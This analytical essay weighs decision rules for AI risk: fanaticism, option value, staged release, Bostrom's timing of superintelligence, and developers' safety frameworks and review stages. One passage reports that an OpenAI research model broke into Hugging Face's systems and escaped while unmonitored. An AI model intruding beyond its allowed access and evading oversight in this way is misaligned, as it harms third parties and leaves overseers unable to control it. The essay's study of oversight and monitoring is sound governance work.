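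Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to choose between tiny chances of vast outcomes has one of three unattractive properties. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory sometimes allows a person to refuse a slightly lower chance of winning, however much larger the prize. The remaining theories deny that "better than" is transitive, which Norcross's argument about headaches assumed.

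The same problem arises for losses. A disaster that would kill 10,000 people but is 0.1% less likely seems worse than one that will certainly kill 1,000. If we keep repeating this comparison, we conclude that a 1-in-10²¹ chance of a sufficiently enormous loss is worse than 1,000 certain deaths. Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, uses "fanaticism" for the view that there is always such a loss, however small its probability, and an equally extreme gain. Hayden Wilkinson also uses the term, and Beckstead and Thomas say it means nearly the same as their "recklessness".

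Few people want to be fanatical, but the alternatives are also strange. If badness has a limit, so that further deaths count for less once a great many people have died, then how much it matters to save lives today depends on how many people suffered long ago or in distant galaxies, which nobody can affect. Russell examines this argument and a related one, Wilkinson's Indology argument.

Recklessness leads to contradictions of its own. A gamble that yields 2 units with a probability of 1/2, 4 with a probability of 1/4, 8 with a probability of 1/8 and so on has an infinite expected value. A reckless person would therefore prefer the gamble to any prize it could yield, and after winning would always want to swap the winnings for another turn. They would also prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any guaranteed finite good.

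### Four ways out and their costs

A planner who does not want tiny probabilities to decide everything can limit how much harm any one outcome can count for, ignore very small probabilities, judge each option by its worst case, or set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. Here is how these rules would apply to the AI system that saves 450 lives a year but might kill all of the country's 50 million inhabitants, assuming they face no such danger without it.

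| Rule | Yearly chance of 1 in a million | Yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Release | Refuse |
| No disaster counts as more than a million deaths | Release | Release |
| Ignore chances below 1 in 50,000 | Release | Release |
| Maximin (choose the least bad worst case) | Refuse | Refuse |
| Ceiling of 1 in 500,000 | Release | Refuse |

Bounded utility keeps every expected loss finite, but it encourages gambling once the possible losses are bad enough. If deaths beyond the first million add nothing to the loss, a disaster certain to kill a million people has an expected loss of 1,000,000, while a 99% chance of killing all 50 million has an expected loss of 990,000, so the planner would choose the second. Beckstead and Thomas consider this kind of risk-seeking especially implausible.

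One advantage of ignoring small probabilities is that people already do it all the time. The difficulty is deciding what counts as one outcome. An analyst could divide a 1-in-10,000 disaster into 100 versions that differ in date and place, each with a 1-in-a-million chance, and ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which ranks the outcomes and sets aside the most extreme ones as a group, using them only to break ties. But decisions still depend too heavily on which side of the threshold a probability falls. A planner with a threshold of 1 in 50,000 would rather accept a 1-in-50,001 chance of killing everyone than a 1-in-49,999 chance of killing one person. And 50,000 independent releases, each with a risk just under the threshold, would together have a 63% chance of causing ruin.

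Maximin needs no probabilities, which is attractive when nobody knows them. But it would reject the AI system even if the chance of disaster were 1 in a trillion and 450 more people a year would die without the system. It also gives no guidance if the country might perish either way, for instance in a pandemic, because both options then have the same worst case.

Millner notes that decision theorists have developed several rules for cases where the probabilities are unknown. One well-known rule judges each option by its worst expected value across a range of estimates. If the estimates run from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000, the planner assumes 500 expected deaths and refuses. This rule is much less extreme than maximin, but whoever supplies the most alarming estimate the planner is willing to consider effectively makes the decision.

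*An Axiomatic Approach to Choice Under Uncertainty with Catastrophic Risks* (2000) derives another compromise, a weighted average of expected utility and a criterion for avoiding improbable catastrophes, but someone still has to choose the weight.

A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe is a category limit that caps a probability instead of an expected number of deaths. AI companies' safety thresholds have a similar purpose. Unlike maximin, a ceiling takes account of probability, and it prevents ordinary benefits from justifying ever larger risks of ruin. But it can lead to more deaths on average. If the system's chance of disaster is 1 in 400,000, the expected loss is 125 deaths a year, and a ceiling of 1 in 500,000 forbids the system even if it would save 325 more people a year than that. Applying the ceiling also requires the same guesses as calculating expected value, since someone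 has to judge whether a system's risk exceeds it.

Limiting the risk of each release gives little protection if there are many releases. With a limit of 0.1% each, 1,000 releases could still bring the chance of ruin to 63%. The authorities would do better to limit the total risk, for example to 1% over all releases, and subtract each new system's risk from what is left. Companies would have to share this allowance, because if ten companies each had their own 1%, the combined chance of ruin would be nearly 10%. An early release with small benefits could then use up the allowance that a later, more valuable one needed.

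## Irreversible outcomes and the value of waiting

Ruin is enormous and permanent, but a harm can be one without the other. When an automated car kills one pedestrian, the loss is small compared with the country's yearly death toll, but nobody can undo it. A software fault that stopped every car in the country for a week might cost billions, but people would recover. An ordinary expected-value calculation includes the size of a loss but often leaves out the possibility that the authorities will learn they were wrong and be unable to change course.

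Reversing a release is different from reversing the harm it did. If the authorities withdraw a fleet of automated cars, they prevent further deaths but cannot undo the ones the cars have already caused. By contrast, the release of a published AI model can be permanent, while the only harm so far may be fraud whose victims a court could compensate.

*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) calls a change practically irreversible if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to undo it. By that definition, deploying a fleet of automated vehicles may be easy to reverse in the first year but practically irreversible by the thirtieth, when few people can still drive.

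### What a year of waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can be too favourable to irreversible actions. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) restates the problem as a choice between developing a natural resource now and preserving it. Development is irreversible, but an owner who preserves the resource can still develop it later. Waiting therefore has additional value if the owner will know more by then. According to the OECD, this value depends on the combination of uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn.

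Suppose the authorities in the invented country are considering a new system that has a 20% chance of being harmful. If it is harmless, it brings benefits of 10 in the first year and 100 later. If it is harmful and they cannot withdraw it, it costs 200. Releasing it now is worth

0.8 × (10 + 100) − 0.2 × 200 = 48.

That is better than never releasing it, which is worth zero. But suppose another year of study would show for certain whether the system is harmful. The authorities could then release it only if it was harmless, so waiting is worth

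0.8 × 100 = 80.

Waiting gives up first-year benefits worth 8 on average and avoids an expected loss of 40. If the authorities could instead withdraw a harmful system after a loss of 20, releasing it now would be worth

0.8 × 110 − 0.2 × 20 = 84,

which is slightly better than waiting.

Fisher and Hanemann define quasi-option value as the value of waiting when information will arrive, minus the value of waiting when it will not. If the authorities waited a year, learned nothing and released the irreversible system anyway, the expected net benefit would be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40. Waiting is worth 80 when the information will arrive, so the quasi-option value is 80 − 40 = 40. Without the information, waiting would be worse than releasing at once.

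Releasing now can be better than waiting even when the quasi-option value is positive. With a 2% chance of harm, the quasi-option value would still be 4, but releasing now would be worth 103.8 and waiting only 98. Waiting is better than releasing now once the chance of harm exceeds about 4.8%, while releasing now is better than never releasing until the chance reaches about 35%. Between those figures, the system passes a simple cost-benefit test, but the authorities should still hold it back for a year.

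If the study never flags a harmless system as harmful, it needs to detect only slightly more than one in five harmful systems for waiting to be better than an irreversible release.

### When only use reveals the harm

If people can discover the harm only by using the system, the authorities learn nothing by waiting a year. They lose that year's benefits and face the same risk later.

| Can they withdraw the system? | What reveals the harm | Release now | Wait a year |
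|---|---|---|---|
| No | Time or study | 48 | 80 |
| Yes, after a loss of 20 | Time or study | 84 | 80 |
| No | Only use | 48 | 40 |
| Yes, after a loss of 20 | Only use | 84 | 76 |

Fisher and Hanemann accept that the case for some development is stronger when only development provides information. Finding out whether there is oil off the California coast, for example, requires exploratory wells. But they think such cases are less common than those where people can get the information without development. Biologists can study the medicinal properties of wild plants without anyone destroying the plants' habitat. An automated car presents both kinds of problem. Engineers can test its brakes on a closed track, but they can't learn there how pedestrians will behave once half the traffic has no driver.

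### Acemoglu and Lensman on gradual adoption

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) assumes that people learn about danger simply as time passes. In its model, each sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster, such as generative AI. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. If it does, some of the sectors already using it cannot switch back. The paper's example is secondary education, where it may be impossible to stop the use of language models even after it becomes clear that they harm learning.

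Every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If μ₀ is the initial probability of a disaster and λ its yearly rate of arrival if there is to be one, the probability after t uneventful years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) / (μ₀e^(−λt) + 1 − μ₀).

Acemoglu and Lensman set μ₀ at 20%, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser misuses. They set λ at 5%, so a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. The probability that a disaster is coming then falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

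A sector should switch to a new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. In one numerical example, half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it after a disaster, with yearly damages of one to five times their output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, but almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8%.

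Surprisingly, the better technology spreads more slowly, because damages grow with its capabilities. At the model's discount rate of 4%, permanent damage that grows by 2.6% a year counts as 71 times its first year's amount, and growth of 3.8% raises that to 500 times. The result is therefore very sensitive to the small gap between the assumed discount and growth rates. Putting the same figures into the model's rule also shows that the least dangerous sectors should switch sooner when growth is faster, after about 9 years instead of 18. Where damages are smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption.

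Private companies would adopt the technology too early because they ignore some of the damage it does to others. Acemoglu and Lensman propose taxes on its use, or a rule that keeps it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

### Gans on learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes the assumption about learning and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In its two-period model, adoption brings a benefit b in each period and, if the technology is harmful, a larger damage d. The chance of discovering the harm in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so nobody can discover it without some adoption.

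If adoption is reversible, it is best to adopt fully at once when the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)b / (d + δb),

where δ is the weight on the second period. (Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoffs imply a plus.) With b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9, the limit is 39%. Without any learning it would be 25%. Between the two, the authorities should accept an expected loss in the first period for the sake of what it teaches them.

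Gans compares the best rate of adoption in the first period with the best rate if learning were impossible. An optimist here is someone who would adopt in that case, and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| | Learning through use | Learning through time or laboratory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible adoption | Faster | No change |
| Irreversible adoption | Slower for an optimist, possibly faster for a pessimist | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

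The earlier example shows why irreversible adoption has mixed effects. Suppose the authorities release the system to a share x of users, cannot withdraw it from them, and have a chance x of discovering any harm before extending it to everyone. The expected value is

40 + 48x − 40x².

If the probability of harm is 20%, releasing the system to 60% of users gives the highest average gain, 54.4, compared with 48 for a full release. An optimist should therefore withhold the system from 40% of users. If the probability of harm were 40%, a full release would lose 14 on average, but releasing the system to about 54% of users would gain 3.

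Gans has also recommended small experiments instead of a pause, in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Project Syndicate). But his formal model gives little support to very small experiments, because a trial with 10% of users has only a 10% chance of revealing the harm. In the example, such a trial is worth 44.4, less than a full release. If 10% of users were enough to reveal any harm for certain, the trial would be worth 76.8. Fisher and Hanemann similarly argue that the right amount of land development depends on how quickly further development stops providing new information.

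The two models differ mainly in their assumptions about how people discover harms. Acemoglu and Lensman think many misuses will become apparent without widespread adoption. Gans replies that laboratory tests can miss how people adjust. For instance, generative AI might at first demotivate students by making assessment harder, and later help them with personalised teaching. Both arguments are plausible for different harms, so a single rate of adoption for all uses of AI would make little sense.

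### Staged release, and why withdrawal fails

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning and recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may expand an irreversible technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the expansion path it would choose given its own information. A company that knows of a hidden danger can still expand more slowly. In the model, no other policy guarantees society a better result, whatever the company privately learns and even if it bears too little of the harm. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) reaches a similar result with a fixed tax and a hard quota on experimentation.

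A staged release works only if the developer can stop between stages, and withdrawal has to be very reliable to justify releasing early. In the earlier example, suppose an attempt to withdraw a harmful system succeeds with probability q, and that success limits the loss to 20 instead of the full 200. Releasing now is then worth 48 + 36q, which exceeds the 80 from waiting for a study only if q is above 89%.

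Withdrawing an automated system is less likely to succeed once people depend on it. Waymo could stop its freeway rides because passengers had other ways to travel. If a country had closed its bus routes and stopped teaching people to drive, withdrawing every automated car could cause more deaths than the fault itself. The authorities can keep some buses and trained drivers as an alternative, but this costs money every year. In the example, being certain of withdrawal adds 36 to the value of an immediate release. If waiting would reveal the truth anyway, that certainty adds only 4 to the value of the best available plan, so spending more than 4 to secure it would be a mistake.

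A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can withdraw it by switching it off for everyone. This no longer works once other people have copies of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because they can keep using and modifying them. The developer should therefore publish the weights only after stages in which it can still withdraw the model, and publishing them needs stronger evidence than offering access through its servers. Theft of the weights can have the same result, so keeping a release reversible also requires secure servers.

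Even a careful release schedule can fail to limit harms that appear late. If a system starts in 1% of a country's cars and that share doubles every six months, it will be in every car after about three years and four months. A fault that takes five years to develop would show up only after everyone had adopted the system. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that some side effects become visible only with time, however widely people use the technology. A staged release limits such harms only if the early stages last as long as the harm takes to appear, or if later users can still switch back.

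### People who die during the delay

Waiting preserves the country's options, but the deaths that result from the delay are irreversible. Releasing the original automated cars a year later leads to 450 more deaths. Kalra and Groves counted such deaths when they estimated the harm from waiting for safer cars.

A correct calculation of option value also includes the deaths that the system would have prevented during the wait, since waiting gives up that benefit. Nobody can reverse these deaths either, so irreversibility is no reason to count only the deaths that the system causes. In the worked example, waiting was attractive partly because the first year's benefit was only 10. If it were more than 50, releasing at once would be better than waiting for a perfect study, even though the authorities could never withdraw the system.

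### Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) applies this argument to AI that would greatly exceed human abilities. Bostrom compares launching such a system to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligent system could develop treatments for ageing and disease.

Bostrom considers only people now alive. He gives them 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 if medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

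(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so any risk below about 97% is worth taking. If success meant only 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%. Jones's model of AI and growth likewise finds that longer lives justify much more risk than higher consumption does.

Those limits assume a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research steadily reduces the risk, it may be better to wait, and Bostrom's equations imply launching once the risk falls to

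(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is the present yearly death rate (1/40), m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls. The waiting times below come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the launch thresholds follow from the formula.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
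|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is pointless if progress in reducing the risk is very slow, and soon becomes unnecessary if it is very fast. The best wait also depends heavily on how much people value the distant future. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, a discount rate of 3% changes the best wait from none to 29 years.

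Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, or, in his words, "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a further model with safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the tests go well and wait longer if they go badly, which follows the same reasoning as the option-value example.

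### Objections to Bostrom's argument

Like Jones's models, Bostrom's basic model treats a chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of that share of the population. A launch that killed 96% of humanity and gave the rest 1,400 more years would pass his first test. If nobody knew who would survive, each person's remaining life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 56 (0.04 × 1,400). Few people would think this justified the launch, which suggests that life expectancy alone is the wrong standard for a decision of this size.

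Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, which greatly changes how long it recommends waiting. Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, puts all other extinction risks at 0.1% a year, and expects a successful launch to remove them should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI is below 1%. Bostrom's model recommends waiting eight months. But at the model's death rate, about half of the people now alive would die during those 29 years.

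In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of extinction for the prospect of living to 1,000, and that Bostrom ignores their preferences. He gives no survey evidence for this, but many people clearly care about what happens after their deaths. Haggstrom also thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. That is a strong objection to a few companies deciding by themselves, but a long delay also imposes a risk of death on people who might have voted to go ahead.

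Readers commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* add that a powerful AI system could leave people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. Others point out that medical research might extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. He also says he wanted to work out what a concern for existing people alone implies, and that he doesn't endorse it as his overall view.

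Bostrom's paper recommends no particular policy, partly because a pause can go wrong. Work might move to less careful developers, or computing power might accumulate and make later progress more abrupt. A temporary ban might also become permanent, in which case waiting would no longer preserve the option to release. He considers a pause less risky when a leading developer uses its lead over competitors to do safety work, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up. He adds that the leading companies are at most a few months apart, so such a pause could be too short for the intended research.

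## Release decisions for general-purpose AI models

The leading AI companies release new models every few months. Each time, they must decide whether to release a particular model, with a particular set of safeguards, to a particular group of users. Making this decision based on net benefit is much harder for these models than for cars.

### Why the sum is harder than for cars

Analysts can count crashes per mile for a car, which does one job, but no similar unit covers everything people do with a general-purpose AI model, such as writing software, translating letters and talking about their marriages. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers have to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. A model's capabilities also depend on the tools that other people connect to it after release.

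The benefits and harms of a model often fall on different people. The same model may help a programmer finish work early and help a fraudster clone a voice to cheat a pensioner. The pensioner may live in a different country from the programmer and may never use the model.

The harms range from fraud to mass death. Suppose, in an invented example, that a new model would save 100 million people an hour a month, help criminals steal another $500 million a year, and add 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills a million people. An economist might value an hour at $10 and the prevention of a death at $10 million. The time saved is then worth $12 billion a year and the 1,000 expected deaths cost $10 billion, so the net benefit is

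12 − 0.5 − 10 = $1.5 billion a year.

The model passes, but many people would still refuse to release it. A limited aggregationist, for instance, would not weigh saved hours against deaths. The result also depends on a guess about how much the model adds to the chance of an attack. If the added chance were 1 in 800, the model would fail by $1 billion.

International standards differ on whether a risk assessment should include benefits. ISO 31000, a general standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which deals with safety, covers only how likely and how severe harm to people is. Ziosi and colleagues compare the two and give Guide 51 priority for advanced AI.

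### May benefits offset a risk?

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy that names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards a model needs once it has those capabilities. The frameworks differ on whether a model's benefits can justify the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, explicitly allows benefits to be weighed against risks. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks the company has identified, and if so why. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic dropped that commitment because a careful developer that paused alone might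 leave the field to less careful ones.

Anthropic's policy still contains something like a threshold. If the company has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Leading companies are seldom more than a few months apart, so the commitment may rarely apply for long, though Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

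*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the third version of Anthropic's policy, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions explicitly allowed for competitors that did not make similar commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says one advantage of the new reports is that they let the company signal that the risk from the whole industry is unacceptable. But Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer normally make the final decision, and a company that earns money from a model has an obvious reason to estimate the model's benefits generously. Outside review is required only in limited circumstances, such as when a report on a highly capable model has significant redactions.

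OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 sets thresholds for a model's capability in dangerous fields. The company does not deploy a model with "High" capability in such a field until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, it needs such safeguards during development as well. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. The framework has no provision for accepting weak safeguards in return for a large benefit, but Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with critical risk if a rival had already released a similar one.

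OpenAI may still release a model that crosses a threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Because Astra had reached this threshold, OpenAI required stronger safeguards for its release, and has since released it to the public.

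Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, the company had to assess a safety case for each "critical capability level" a model had reached before making that model generally available. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered only catastrophic outcomes that were "net new", meaning that people could not already bring them about as described with existing tools and without advanced AI. If a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios, Meta would stop developing it. If the model would only give significant help towards one, Meta would not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk. Meta said that it considered benefits as well as risks, but both thresholds applied regardless of the benefits.

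Whether an outcome passes the "net new" test depends on how specifically analysts describe it. A poison attack on a city may already be possible, but perhaps not for two people with $5,000. Meta's definition accounted for this by including scale, cost and the type of attacker. Without these details, analysts would miss a model that made an old kind of attack much cheaper.

| Company and version | What can hold back a release | Role of benefits |
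|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Lack of a strong safety argument, if the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model | May justify remaining risks |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards that do not sufficiently reduce the risk | No rule for offsetting a risk |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | An inadequate safety case for any critical level reached | No rule for offsetting a risk |
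| Meta, February 2025 | Significant help towards a catastrophic outcome that is "net new" | Considered, but the thresholds still apply |

In practice, thresholds and weighing differ less than they seem to, because words such as "sufficiently" let the company decide how much risk is too much. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. That second weakness matters most for novel harms, because a framework built around a fixed list of dangers can miss a new one. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in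 practice. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

Some of these commitments now have legal force. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law could also encourage companies to promise less.

### OpenAI's reviews and safety cases

OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August 2026, after concluding that Astra might reach the Critical level and after another of its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires monitoring for its most capable training runs, which adds about 20% to the computing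 they need.

The model responsible was mainly a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A rule that applied only to public release would not have covered it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, therefore covers three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表*, a 2026 article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, a model must pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next. The review evaluates both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is too weak, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release.

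Research, internal use and public release need different safeguards. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model from the internet and monitoring it. Staff then use the model in real work, where it can reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. Public release brings many more users, some of whom will try to make the model do harm, so OpenAI adds tests and investigates misuse afterwards. Outside experts also test its most capable models before release.

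OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any advanced training run continues. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain how older industries use safety cases, which argue from evidence that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. British nuclear engineers formally introduced them in 1965. Engineers develop a safety case from the start of design until the system goes out of use. The authors object that AI researchers often write one only at the end, to show that tests have found nothing wrong. An aircraft is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights without a crash are only part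 of the evidence.

Their criticism applies less to OpenAI's plan, which starts with training. A general-purpose model still has no single application or environment, so a developer has to either limit the argument to particular dangers or cover a huge range of uses. Either way, a safety case is used to judge whether the risk is acceptable, not to calculate whether the model does more good than harm.

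### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to the risk people already face from existing tools. A model adds almost no marginal risk if it gives a criminal only the help that a search engine and a textbook already provide. Marginal risk is the right measure to use in a net-benefit calculation. It can be negative, for example if a model helps defenders repair software faster than it helps attackers break in.

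The difficulty is that each release changes the baseline for the next. Suppose existing tools imply a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophic attack, and that each new model raises the chance by 5% of its current level. A rule that allows increases of up to 20% would approve every model. After 20 releases, the yearly chance would be

1% × 1.05²⁰ ≈ 2.7%.

A rule that always compared the total with the original 1% would block the fourth release, when the chance reaches 1.22%. Anthropic uses a similar fixed baseline in one part of its policy. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, it suggests comparing with a world that has only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline prevents gradual drift, but under it a company can be held responsible for dangers that its rivals have already made unavoidable.

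When several companies are about to release similar models, each can find that its own release adds no risk, even though the releases together do. Suppose the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 if neither of two companies releases its model, and 5 in 1,000 if either or both do. If each company expects the other to release its model, each correctly calculates that its own release adds nothing, but together they add 4 in 1,000. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken the whole industry's standards over time.

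Anthropic answers that stopping unilaterally would not help and could make matters worse. That is reasonable if the rival really will release its model and if the careful company uses its position to make the industry safer, but it is also convenient for Anthropic. As a check, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must approve the report when the company relies heavily on marginal risk. The report must then compare the company's models with its competitors' and set out the benefits of continuing. Anthropic also says it will acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

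### The EU Code and the problem of combining risks

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. The Code's safety chapter covers "systemic" risks from the most advanced models, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses these risks for the models the framework covers.

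Developers who sign the Code must set criteria in advance for accepting each systemic risk. These criteria are usually measurable levels of capability. Developers must then decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. If either is not, they must add safeguards, restrict the model, withhold it or withdraw it, and then assess it again.

The criteria must include a safety margin to allow for errors in the tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that users bypass. For instance, a company might treat a model as dangerous once it can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks. If better tools typically raise scores by ten percentage points after release, a model that scores 50% in testing should count as having reached the limit. The Code sets no numerical limits, so a company can satisfy it with a lenient limit and a careful margin.

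The Code requires a judgement about overall risk but gives no formula for making it. Ziosi and colleagues identify this as an open problem for the whole field, which has no agreed way to combine separate risks into one judgement or to say whether one unacceptable risk should settle the decision.

The choice matters even in a simple case. Suppose a company scores four risks as fractions of their limits:

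| Model | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| B | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Suppose a company scores each risk of two models against a limit for that risk. Model A stays within every limit, while model B exceeds one but has a much lower total score. The company may release only A if exceeding any limit rules out release, but B is much safer if only the total counts. Adding the scores assumes that the limits are equally strict, which is doubtful when one concerns fraud and another concerns a pandemic. But checking only the separate limits would let a company keep adding risks that fall just below them. Using a limit for each risk and another for the total avoids both problems, as long as somebody can justify the limit on the total.

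### Giving up a capability

A developer can also reduce one category of harm by weakening the model's abilities in that area. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, still well above its predecessor's 33%.

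Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement, as the score rose by 48 points when it could have risen by 57.5. The share of tasks that the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Whether this made the release much safer depends on which tasks it failed. The small fall in the score could prevent a lot of harm if amateurs would need the model's help with those tasks to break into hospitals, but it prevents little if attackers can manage with the other 81%.

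The loss of hacking skill also affects people who test their own systems for weaknesses. OpenAI can limit this effect by offering stronger cybersecurity tools only to vetted defenders, as it does in its Daybreak programme. Moonshot couldn't do this because it published the model's weights in November, so it had to choose one level of hacking skill for everybody. People who download the weights may also be able to restore some of the missing skill by training their copies further.

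Moonshot's choice resembles a category limit more than netting, because it reduced one danger and gave up some useful work to do so. But a score of 81% is not strictly a limit. A regulator would need to know how much skill is too much, and the answer would probably depend on whether the regulator compared the model with its predecessor or with the closed models already on sale.

### Chatbots and suicide

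Suicide is rare among the hundreds of millions of people who use chatbots. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

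These figures describe ChatGPT's users and don't measure its effect on them. In American government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having had serious thoughts of suicide in the past year. A service with 800 million users would therefore have many conversations with suicidal people even if it harmed nobody. It could help people in those conversations as well as harm them.

There is some evidence that chatbots can help people's mental health. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, and 30 of them volunteered that it had stopped them from attempting suicide. These reports deserve weight, but the students had chosen to use Replika, and the survey had no comparison group. Heinz and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of Therabot, a chatbot designed for therapy, with 210 adults. Symptoms of depression fell more among those who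 used it than among those on a waiting list. Researchers supervised Therabot closely, so the result is weak evidence about general chatbots used without such supervision.

Evidence of harm comes from tests and individual cases. McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous, but they did not reliably distinguish between intermediate levels of risk. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, a problem that short tests would miss.

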